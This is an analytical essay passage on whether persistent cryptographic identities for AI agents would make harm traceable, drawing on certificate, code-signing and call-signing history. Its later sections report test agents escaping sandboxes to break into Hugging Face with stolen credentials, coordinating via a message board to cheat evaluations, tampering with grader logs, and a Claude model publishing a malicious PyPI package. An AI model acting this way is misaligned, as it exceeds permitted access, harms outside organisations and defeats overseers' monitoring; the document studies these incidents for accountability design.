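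None of these tokens records what the buyer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to do this with signed "mandates". An intent mandate records the buyer's instruction, and a cart mandate approves a particular purchase. The agent can generate the cart mandate on the buyer's behalf if the purchase exactly meets the intent mandate's conditions. An order for forty pallets would fail if the buyer had specified four, but it might pass if the buyer had only written "restock solvent" and the order cost less than the spending limit.

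### Where the chain breaks

In practice there is often no chain, because the agent uses the buyer's login. South and colleagues cite Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. Users logged in to sites for it, and the browser stored their sessions as cookies. This made it hard for users to restrict Operator's access or review what it had done. Sites see almost no difference between a click from such an agent and one from its user.

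Even a proper chain can break when an agent uses a tool. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. The agent proves its identity to an MCP server, which then logs in separately to a service such as GitHub. When South's white paper appeared, MCP did not fully specify that second login, and developers often improvised. If the MCP server uses its own API key, GitHub will log the server's name but not the buyer's or the agent's.

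For older software, the white paper recommends gateways that accept a detailed agent token and swap it for the plain API key the software expects. Companies can then adopt agent identities without replacing that software, but its records won't show which agent made a request. To find out, an investigator would have to match those records against the gateway's logs.

MCP also let an agent, or any other program, register automatically with a server and receive a client ID that wasn't linked to a developer or company. South considers this a critical flaw because it leaves no paper trail and allows mass registrations.

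The largest gap is between organisations. The wholesaler's own systems accept tokens from its authorisation server, but a freight company has no reason to accept them without a prior arrangement. The freight company's agent may also pass the job to a third firm, and the last service in line would then need to verify every step back to the buyer. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) says that existing token systems were designed for one trust domain (a set of systems under common control) and only a few steps of delegation. South's white paper likewise says that OAuth works well for an agent inside one company while its user is present, and much less well beyond that. An investigator would most need the delegation chain when a job crosses several firms, because no single company holds all the logs.

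### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

- For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.
- Seven published a stable user agent string together with the network addresses that the agent uses, which lets a website check one against the other.
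- Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local network addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's.
- Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Each product counts once, however much traffic it produces, and thirteen of the thirty are business platforms that generally leave disclosure to the customer. The count is also almost a year old. Cloudflare and Vercel, which handle traffic for many websites, were already backing Web Bot Auth in October 2025, so signing may have spread since.

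Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, since an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and so may ignore robots.txt, the file in which site owners list the pages automated visitors should not access. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had also used undeclared crawlers with generic signatures to get around blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The developer of Browser Use, another product, advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

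Websites could change these incentives. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots. Agents without IDs could still use the service, but websites would limit how often they could make certain requests, such as payments. In their later paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A developer that adopts them early therefore becomes easier to block and may get little in return.

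### Official work in late 2026

NIST was still planning its standards work in late 2026. On 10 November, Galluzzo gave a conference talk on the public response to NIST's February concept paper and the agency's next steps.

The IETF is further along with credentials than with audit trails. Its WIMSE working group develops workload identity for systems that span several environments. The group's draft on workload credentials covers how a program presents its identity and ties a key to it. According to IETF notes from July 2026, the draft had reached the group's final review, and the goal was to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco. At a separate session in Vienna on 23 July, participants considered a new working group on how agents communicate (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

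*AI-Auth* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF, applies SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth to agents. It requires each agent to have a unique identifier, but the identifier has to be unique only within one trust domain, which could be a single company, and stable only for the lifetime of the workload identity, which could be a few minutes. Unlike Tomašev and colleagues' permanent registry, this would create many separate identities linked by delegation records. Without those records, an investigator would have only valid but unconnected identifiers.

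Work on joining up the records is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposed an IETF session on tracing agents' actions across services. A companion draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes records that would let an investigator reconstruct the full chain from a user's intent to the final action, even if the delegation changed along the way. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting, as Flanagan reports. The session was a "birds of a feather", which the IETF uses to explore a subject before deciding whether to set up a working group.

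US intelligence agencies want a more unified scheme. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, spoke at a defence conference in Tampa in August 2026 about what Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) calls digital birth certificates for AI agents. Under "zero trust", agencies give each user and device as little access as possible and keep checking them, but Cossa worries that people now give agents everything they need to work independently. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the government had no common identity system across agencies, and that Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn.

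Intelligence agencies are well placed to enforce such a scheme because they control their own networks and can refuse any agent without a certificate. An online shop is less able to enforce one, because requiring signed requests at the end of 2025 would have meant turning away 29 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index.

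## What do web certificates and signed phone calls show about verified identity?

Browser makers, operating-system companies and telephone regulators have had more success getting websites, programs and callers to identify themselves than an online shop can expect with agents. Browsers warn users away from sites without a valid certificate, Windows and macOS treat unsigned programs as suspect, and US phone companies must sign the calls they place on internet-based networks. Spies, malware authors and fraudsters have spent years attacking these systems. Agent identity has no comparable history yet, so those attacks are the closest evidence of what happens once a verified identity is worth faking.

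### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government. In 2011 an intruder used its servers to make certificates for sites that had nothing to do with it. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstruct the events:

- **17 June:** The intruder gets into DigiNotar's public web servers.
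- **1 July:** The intruder reaches the protected part of the network, which holds the servers that issue certificates.
- **10 July:** The intruder issues the first false certificates, including one that works for any address ending in google.com.
- **19 July:** Staff repair a routine test that had stopped working, and it shows that the certificates issued don't match the company's records. They revoke the false ones they can find and soon believe the problem is over.
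- **4 August:** Someone begins using the Google certificate on a large scale in Iran.
- **28 August:** A Gmail user in Iran posts on a Google forum about a strange warning from the Chrome browser.
- **29 August:** DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate.

DigiNotar therefore took 32 days to notice the intruder, and 73 days to revoke the certificate that did the most harm.

The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses, which sent people trying to reach Google to the attacker's machine. That machine presented the DigiNotar certificate, and most browsers accepted it. The attacker could then read emails and collect passwords and login cookies. Many browsers also checked with DigiNotar that the certificate was still valid, so DigiNotar's logs recorded victims' network addresses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 addresses,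 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others they sampled belonged to services that hide a user's location. The interim report, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, put the Iranian share above 99%. The number of addresses is only a rough count of the people affected, since several users can share an address.

Prins lists 531 false certificates, for names including Facebook, Skype, Twitter and the CIA. There may have been more, because the Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records and the intruder had tampered with logs that DigiNotar kept on the same servers as the certificate software. A single user name and password worked on all of those servers, and the password was weak enough to guess by trying combinations.

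Google had no control over DigiNotar's password. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, and any authority on the list could vouch for any site, even if the site's owner had never dealt with it, so an attacker needed to break into only the least protected one. Chrome showed a warning because Google had built in an extra check for certificates on its own sites. Most sites had no such protection.

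Browser makers responded by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. The removal hurt its honest customers, including lawyers, notaries and ministries. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder could have made certificates that looked the same as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

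An agent identity scheme would have the same weakness if it let many issuers vouch for any agent. Suppose the solvent supplier accepts certificates from fifty identity providers, any of which can certify "the wholesaler's purchasing agent". The wholesaler is then only as safe as the least careful provider. Some designs avoid this by restricting each issuer to its own names. OpenAI publishes the key for ChatGPT Agent on its own website, so someone who steals another agent company's keys can't use them to impersonate ChatGPT Agent. However, a supplier fetching OpenAI's key relies on the web certificate for OpenAI's site, so even this design depends on the certificate system that failed in 2011.

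### Public logs of certificates

The false Google certificate lasted as long as it did partly because Google had no way of knowing it existed. After the attack, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes such certificates visible. An authority that issues a web certificate submits it to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. The logs use chained hashes, so an operator can't quietly delete or alter an entry. Chrome and Safari reject certificates without receipts. Anyone can search the logs for certificates in their name.

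Without a log receipt, the false Google certificate issued by DigiNotar's intruder would have failed in browsers that require one. With a receipt, it would have been in the logs, where Google could have found it within a day or so instead of waiting for a user to complain. But the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only organizations that monitor them. Google has the staff to do this, but a small company may not.

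The logs are also under strain. *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025) reported that three malfunctioned in a single month and had to shut down.

A similar log for agents would let the wholesaler spot a "purchasing agent" certificate that it had never requested. This would work well for names that last for years, but badly for instances. If the wholesaler kept 1,000 instances running at all times, each for two minutes, and logged a certificate for every one, it would add 720,000 entries a day, and its competitors could see how many agents it ran and when. It would make more sense to publish the lasting names and keep the instance labels in private records. Neither Certificate Transparency nor a similar log for agents would contain any record of the forty pallets of solvent, because such logs record the certificates that authorities issue, not what anyone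 does with them.

### Why expiry replaced revocation

When browsers checked the false Google certificate with DigiNotar's status server, the server returned "good". Prins explains that it normally returned this for any serial number it didn't recognise, in line with the standard at the time. Since the certificate was missing from the records, it passed every check until someone revoked it by hand. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for unknown numbers.

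Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is difficult even when the authority's status server is well run. A browser can download a list of all the certificates the authority has revoked, but the list may be long. It can instead ask about one certificate at a time, but this slows down pages that load content from dozens of sites and reveals to the authority which sites the user is visiting. If no answer arrives, browsers have usually loaded the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at one authority would cut off all its customers. An attacker who controls the connection can therefore bypass the check by blocking the request.

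The authority also has to revoke the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers set the rules for web certificates, gives it 24 hours to do so in some cases. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that authorities don't consistently meet such deadlines, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected.

Expiry is much simpler, because the browser only has to compare the date in the certificate with its own clock. So in April 2025 the Forum voted to shorten the lives of certificates. Apple proposed the ballot, and 25 authorities voted for it while five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. As *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out, the maximum life fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then an authority will also have to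 recheck that a customer controls its domain if the last check is more than ten days old.

In the mailing-list thread *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, argued against the last step, though it later voted for the ballot. It pointed out that governments don't make everyone renew their passport each year just because people sometimes change their names. It expected to issue eight times as many certificates and doubted that the transparency logs could handle the volume. It also thought that a well-placed attacker could do damage with a certificate that lasted only five days.

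The DigiNotar dates give a rough test of the new 47-day limit. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it and after more than three weeks of mass interception. In 2025 the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was preparing to offer six-day certificates. Investigators found no trace of the intruder after 24 July, so a six-day certificate would have expired before mass interception began on 4 August, unless the intruder had post-dated it. Expiry helps only if it comes before the harm, and an AI agent can place a ruinous order in seconds. A 47-day lifetime would therefore be far too long for an agent's credentials, and even a one-hour lifetime would only limit how often a thief could repeat the order.

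Websites have kept their names even as certificate lifetimes have shortened. Google.com has had the same name and reputation since 2011, although Google has replaced its certificate many times. The ballot limits the lifetime of certificates rather than keys, so a site can renew a certificate with its old key, but renewal software commonly makes a new one. On the web, the persistent part of an identity is therefore the name, and the keys behind it can change often, even though "persistent cryptographic identity" sounds like a key that lasts for years.

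This carries over well to agents. The wholesaler could keep the name "purchasing agent" for a decade while changing the agent's keys every hour. The weak point would then be the renewal system. Anyone who took over the account that requests new keys would keep getting them. A misbehaving agent would also keep getting them until somebody told the issuer to stop, and stopping renewal is only one part of halting the agent.

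The enforcement carries over less well to agents. Ristić recalls that Apple imposed the 398-day limit in 2020 when the certificate authorities wouldn't agree to it. The authorities had to comply because a certificate that Apple's devices reject is of little use to a website. Nobody has that kind of power over agents. The nearest equivalents may be companies such as Cloudflare, which could refuse unsigned agents on behalf of many websites.

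### Certificates bought for malware

DigiNotar's intruder had to break into a certificate authority to get false certificates, but malware authors later found that they could buy real ones. Software publishers use code-signing certificates to sign their programs, and Windows is less likely to warn users about a signed program from a publisher with a good record. A study of malware from 2003 to 2014 found that most of the certificates involved had been stolen from honest publishers, but *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) found signs that this had changed by 2017.

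Kozák and colleagues studied both sides of the trade. They searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites for sellers, and identified four leading ones. One opened an online shop in August 2017. They wrote a program that recorded the shop's stock every five minutes for 104 days, and saw it sell 41 certificates for a total of $16,150. A standard certificate cost $350 or $500, and one that involved stricter identity checks cost $2,500.

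The researchers also collected malware that users had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They found 14,221 malicious programs with valid signatures, made with 1,163 certificates. For 603 of the certificates, a trusted timestamp showed when they were used to sign malware. About 45% of these were used this way within a month of being issued. Certificates last one to three years, and thieves would be expected to steal them at any point in that time, so this early use suggests that many of the certificates went straight from the issuing authority to criminals.

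Five of the certificates probably came from the online shop. They matched its stock by issuing authority, country and date. Kozák and colleagues calculate that such a match would happen by chance about once in 200,000 times. The publishers named in them were young British companies, some only about a month old, with no sign that software was their main business. They may have been shell companies, or real ones that the seller was impersonating.

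These figures are nine years old and cover only the part of the market that researchers could see, but they still matter for agents. The authorities' checks may have worked exactly as intended, because confirming that a company exists doesn't show that it will behave honestly. A registered firm with an identified owner could get agent credentials in the same way, and a few hundred dollars is a small expense for someone planning to cheat a supplier out of forty pallets of solvent.

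One seller charged $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one that already had a good reputation with Microsoft's download filter. According to the online shop, building such a reputation took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software. If suppliers start giving better terms to agents with a long clean record, someone will probably build clean records to sell. They could have an agent place a few hundred small, honest orders, then sell the agent and its key to a new owner.

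Shorter certificate lifetimes help less with code signing than on the web. CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) records a vote by certificate authorities to shorten the lifetimes of code-signing certificates too. But if a program is signed and timestamped while its certificate is valid, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, so shorter lifetimes have little effect on criminals who use a certificate in its first month.

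In the more recent *MALET & Katalina*, Attigah and Igbe (2026) analysed 44,804 malicious macOS programs and found that only 7% were signed. The makers of the rest mostly had to persuade users to click past a warning, which evidently works. The platforms differ and the samples aren't comparable, so this doesn't show that the Windows trade has shrunk. It does show that criminals don't need to defeat an identity check they can easily avoid. A supplier that asks agents for signatures but still accepts unsigned orders should expect its worst customers to send unsigned ones.

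By the time of the study, Apple had revoked the certificates of 816 of the 2,869 malicious programs that had a signature from a recognised authority. In half of the revocations that Attigah and Igbe timed, Apple revoked the certificate within a day of its issue, but a tenth took more than 576 days. One certificate stayed valid for almost ten years after malware signed with it first appeared on VirusTotal.

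Attigah and Igbe also found a clear benefit from persistent names. Apple gives every developer account a permanent "Team ID", which appears in all of its certificates. Some of these IDs appeared in several malicious programs from a family that US authorities have linked to North Korea. Although the IDs hadn't kept the malware out, they later helped the researchers connect programs that might otherwise have looked unrelated.

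### Signed phone calls

The US system for signing calls is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. It is meant to stop "spoofing", in which a caller displays somebody else's number. When a customer makes a call, the phone company that puts it on the network signs a small packet of data. This contains the calling number, the company's name and one of three letters, known as attestation levels:

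- **A:** The company knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- **B:** The company knows its customer but hasn't verified the number.
- **C:** The company can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came in from abroad.

The company at the other end looks up the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the letter to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. The signature comes from the phone company, not the caller, much as ChatGPT Agent's signature comes from OpenAI, not the user. An A doesn't mean the call is honest, because a swindler calling from their own number could properly receive one.

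TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share so far, compared with 42.3% in TransNexus' April 2026 statistics. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls that several hundred phone companies using its products received from other companies, so they aren't a random sample of American calls.

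Many of the missing signatures are probably lost in transit because older telephone networks can't carry them. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association, considers this the main obstacle to the system. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects some signers of deliberately routing calls through old networks to remove their own names. A gateway that replaces an AI agent's detailed token with a plain API key also removes identifying information, and the agent's operator could choose such a gateway to avoid being identified.

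The A-level is also a poor guide where it matters most. Each month TransNexus identifies the ten phone companies with the highest share of apparent robocalls among the calls they sign. In August these companies gave an A to 71% of all the calls they signed, including any legitimate ones. The figure had been 63.8% in April and 98.6% in TransNexus' July 2026 statistics. It varies widely because it depends on only ten companies, and the list can change from month to month.

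In August, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls across the whole sample, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls, so the letters do carry some information. An A from an average phone company is useful evidence, but an A from a company that gives one to nearly everybody is close to worthless.

*Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cites an analysis by bankers' and other trade associations of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of banks, shops and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or B attestation. The notice also describes how Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's word that it could use the numbers.

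Phone companies have little reason to be strict about which calls they vouch for, because they earn money from those calls. Some also don't know who is calling. If a company sells service to a reseller, which resells it to another, the company that signs the call may know only the first reseller. The same thing could happen when one firm's agent passes a job to another firm's agent.

Enforcement against false signatures has also been fairly weak. A phone company needs a token from an industry body, the Governance Authority, before it can get a certificate. The FCC reports that the Authority has never, on its own initiative, permanently revoked a token for false attestations. It has done so only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The Authority did revoke some tokens after the FCC took action, and it says that other companies fixed their problems and kept or regained their tokens. Its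 annual report, STI-GA (2026), adds that when the FCC removed many companies from a database that phone companies must join, only a few lost the ability to sign calls. A company could have a second entry under the name of an affiliate or owner.

Of the three systems, this one looks most like the agent identities now in use, because the platform vouches for its customers. If platforms start adding claims such as "we have verified this user", they will face the same temptation to vouch too readily. They are better placed to resist it, because a handful of large companies run the best-known agents and have reputations to protect, whereas the FCC's database lists 10,872 voice providers. But anyone can run an agent on an open model, and a scheme that lets every such operator vouch for its own agents would soon have operators like the ten worst signers of phone calls.

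### The FCC's proposals and the case for signing

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to tighten the system. Its proposals, which were open for public comment and not yet binding, fall into three groups:

- **Removing bad companies.** Phone companies would have to find out who owns and runs any company whose calls they carry. The Governance Authority would have to make similar checks before issuing a token, seek out evidence of misuse and permanently remove offenders. The FCC asked whether ten working days would be long enough for it to review a case.
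- **Making the letters mean more.** The three levels would become part of the FCC's own rules. To give an A, a company would need to have assigned the number to the customer itself, or to see a certificate from the company that did.
- **Closing gaps.** The FCC would end some exemptions, make the company that deals directly with the caller choose the letter, and stop companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks.

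The signatures on the Biden calls were valid, so a longer key would have made no difference. The FCC wants to change who may sign calls, what they must check beforehand and what happens to them if they lie. Designers of agent identities would have to settle the same questions, and doing so would be easier before thousands of companies hold signing keys.

Defenders of call signing reply that it was always meant to do more than block bad calls. It also helps with "traceback", which means following a suspicious call to its source. Investigators can go straight to the company that signed the call, instead of starting with the last phone company and asking each one in turn where the call came from. The FCC says that signing supports this work. TNS, a call-analytics company, described traceback as a critical part of the system in the same February 2026 report that found declining trust in the A-level.

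This is a good argument, and it holds even when the letter is false, because a company that gives an A to a fraudster's calls has still put its own name on each of them. But neither the FCC notice nor TNS gives a figure for how much time signing saves, and close to half of calls still arrive without a signature. A signature leads investigators to a phone company, which must still know who its customer was and be willing to tell them.

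## Does a persistent identity make harm easier to trace?

A verifiable identity helps with only some of the steps in tracing an agent. Investigators who trace a signed phone call still have to identify the caller after they identify the phone company, and tracing an agent takes more steps than that.

### From a logged action to a responsible party

An investigator can trace the order for the forty pallets only if the supplier's software logged it with the agent's signed identity. That identity has to lead to the instance that placed the order, and the instance has to lead to a person or firm responsible for it. If any of these steps fails, the investigator has to guess from timestamps again.

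Some invented rates show how the losses add up. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 harmful actions:

| What has to go right | Invented success rate | Actions still traceable |
|---|---|---|
| A service logs the action | 90% | 900 |
| The log entry carries a signed identity | 50% | 450 |
| The identity leads to the right instance | 95% | 428 |
| The instance leads to a principal | 90% | 385 |

The overall rate is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 38%. Three of the four steps succeed at least 90% of the time, but investigators still fail to trace the harm in more than 60% of cases. The overall rate can't exceed the lowest individual rate, the 50% for signing. Perfectly matching identities to instances would raise the overall rate only to about 41%, while getting 90% of logged actions signed would raise it to 69%.

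Even 50% is generous, because only one of the thirty agents in Staufer and colleagues' index signed its requests at the end of 2025. If one in thirty harmful actions carried a signature, the total would be under 3%.

The table also does not show that about 22 actions have a signed identity that leads to the wrong instance. These may be worse than actions with no identity, because someone innocent gets blamed. Chan and colleagues say that IDs should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation or be treated as conclusive.

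An agent that does harm repeatedly gives investigators more chances to trace it. If each of three actions had an independent 38% chance of being traceable, the chance of tracing at least one would be about 76%. With a persistent identity, tracing one action would also help investigators find the agent's other signed actions, because they share an identifier. But the chances are rarely independent, because an agent that doesn't sign its first request probably won't sign later ones.

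### A phone scam with sub-agents

Chan and colleagues describe a case in which every step succeeds. A user sets up an agent to run a phone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps with different AI companies, and has each one call victims through a telephone service. The service receives each sub-agent's ID, which names its deployer and links to the original agent's ID, and stores it with the record of the call.

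Some victims complain to the telephone service, which tells the police. The police look up the calls, find the IDs and contact the deployers, getting a warrant if they need one to see the logs. They then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

Without IDs, the police could ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' network addresses, if the telephone service had recorded them. That might take longer and need another warrant. Chan and colleagues therefore concede that, on a conservative view, IDs would save time here but might not let the police do anything they couldn't otherwise do.

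Even without a persistent ID, a sub-agent's network address would probably lead the police to the deployer's data centre, so they would end up asking the same companies for the same logs. The clearest gain from an ID is that it links sub-agents at different companies. Without that link, the police might start ten separate investigations before they noticed that one person was behind all ten. IDs could also save time, which matters while a scam is still running, but nobody has measured how much.

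The link between companies is also the easiest part to break. When the agent opens an account with a second AI company, that company sees a new customer. It can record the original agent's ID only if somebody passes the ID on, which a scammer has good reason not to do. Chan and colleagues worry mainly about a similar problem, that the scammer could choose deployers that don't issue IDs or run the agents without a deployer.

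### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, where they looked for solutions to their test problems.

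By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it had rebuilt the affected machines and analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. The log recorded the attacker's actions, and Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent system running in many short-lived environments. But the company could not identify the model behind the system, or even tell whether this was a commercial model or one the attacker had downloaded and run privately.

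OpenAI's technical report gives the rest of the sequence:

- **11 July:** The agents first get confidential data out of Hugging Face's production systems, and later that day run their own commands there.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network.
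- **20 July:** OpenAI's staff find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They contact Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July but agrees on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI had asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that they were the ones used in the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies made the connection nine days after the agents first got into the production systems and four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

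An agent ID on every request would have shortened this considerably, but it's hard to see how the requests would have carried one. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found exposed online, so the platform's ordinary checks identified the wrong people. They also sent traffic through other companies' services. Even if OpenAI's network had automatically signed all outgoing traffic, routing it through those services could have removed the signature.

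Better identities inside OpenAI might have helped more. Many test runs shared one credential for an internal software package server. Agents used that server to leave each other notes, and the credential didn't identify which run had written each note. After an outage in early July, OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new runs. According to Willison, the agents then found a way to leave notes without logging in.

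OpenAI's staff had traced some of this activity two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led them to the right evaluation, and they saw that its agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A more precise identity wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI believes its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

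### Incidents that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

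The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in its September assessment. It took place in January and came to light in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

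Once Anthropic had found the right transcripts, it didn't need to work out whose agent was responsible, because each run involved a single instance and the company had a record of what it had done. The delay came from not knowing there was anything to trace. If the agents had signed every request, Anthropic's name would have appeared in the victims' logs, but nobody was reading those logs.

A signature could still have helped if the receiving services had checked it automatically and reported it to Anthropic. A test agent that is supposed to be offline should never contact an outside website, so a single report would have been enough to reveal the problem. Something outside the model's control would also have had to sign the requests. A company that believes its agents are offline is unlikely to have set that up, and the error that connected them to the internet might also have let their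 requests bypass the signing system.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

Agents present an ID where someone has set them up to, such as at a payment service or through an approved connection to a company's software. The agents in these incidents got into systems whose operators had never agreed to deal with them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can avoid identification even more easily.

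The Hugging Face case would probably have gone much worse if the operator had been a criminal gang, which wouldn't have asked for the credentials to be cancelled. The companies made the connection because OpenAI investigated its own network and then contacted Hugging Face.

Defenders of IDs reasonably reply that services can restrict agents without one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require certain important services to ask for IDs, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as large financial transactions and services for contacting people. In the phone scam, the telephone service could refuse to connect an agent that had no ID. For other services, Chan and colleagues propose only slowing down unidentified agents.

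These restrictions have to apply to the service itself. If a bank requires IDs only in its official plugin for AI agents, anyone can write another plugin that doesn't require them. The bank also has to recognise that it is dealing with an agent. An agent that logs in with a stolen customer password looks like the customer, and one that gets in through a software flaw bypasses the bank's permission checks.

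In one incident at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get an email address. It couldn't find a free number, and its attempts to get money for one failed. Then it found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it.

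The request for a phone number delayed the model, but the model only had to find one provider with weaker checks. The account it eventually got was traceable to a disposable email address.

People who run their own agents would also need a way to get IDs. Otherwise, they would be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically. This would get more agents to sign, but an automatic certificate needn't reveal who is behind an agent. If such a service raised the share of signed actions in the earlier example from 50% to 90%, but the share of instances leading to a principal fell from 90% to 50%, investigators would still trace 38% of the harm.

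Widespread signing could help indirectly, by leaving fewer unsigned requests to search. Suppose a payment service gets a million requests from agents each day, and 100 of them are harmful and unsigned. If half of the honest requests are signed, the service has about 500,000 unsigned requests to search for the harmful ones. If 99% are signed, it has about 10,000. This works only if the service can tell agents from people. Otherwise it also has to search the requests of all its human customers.

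### Which copy acted, and what it had read

If all 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent share one identity, the log can't show which of them ordered the solvent. A separate label for each instance would show which one placed the order, but not why.

Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation, counted about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that used the message board to help each other cheat on the tests, though they ran in separate environments. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often used stolen credentials that other agents had found and posted on the board. An investigator who identified a single agent and read only its actions would have missed most of what happened.

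Finding the cause required information that no identity contains. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems (22%), and some of these may have been impossible. Of the problems that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from this group. The independent investigators also needed access to the company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

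Working out a single agent's reasons can also be slow. In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had believed PyPI was part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about its models' beliefs. Its researchers had rerun the model from different points in the transcript, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. They concluded that it had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. They could run these tests only because they had the full transcript and the original model.

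For an identity to be useful in this kind of investigation, the logs behind it would have to include:

- the instance that acted, along with the instance or person that started it;
- the exact version of the model, and its instructions and settings;
- everything the instance read before it acted, including messages from other agents and the results of its tool calls;
- each credential it used, and where it got it.

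Chan and colleagues mention that future identifiers might refer to an instance during a particular period. This would suit the wholesaler's case, where the important question is what the instance did before and after it read the poisoned email.

The logs also have to be kept where the agents can't change them. Some agents in OpenAI's tests tried to tamper with their records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. DigiNotar, however, kept its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, so the intruder could alter them.

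The company also has to keep the logs long enough. Anthropic found January's incident in August because it still had the transcript. If it had deleted its transcripts after ninety days, a signature in the victim's records would have led to an instance that nobody could investigate.

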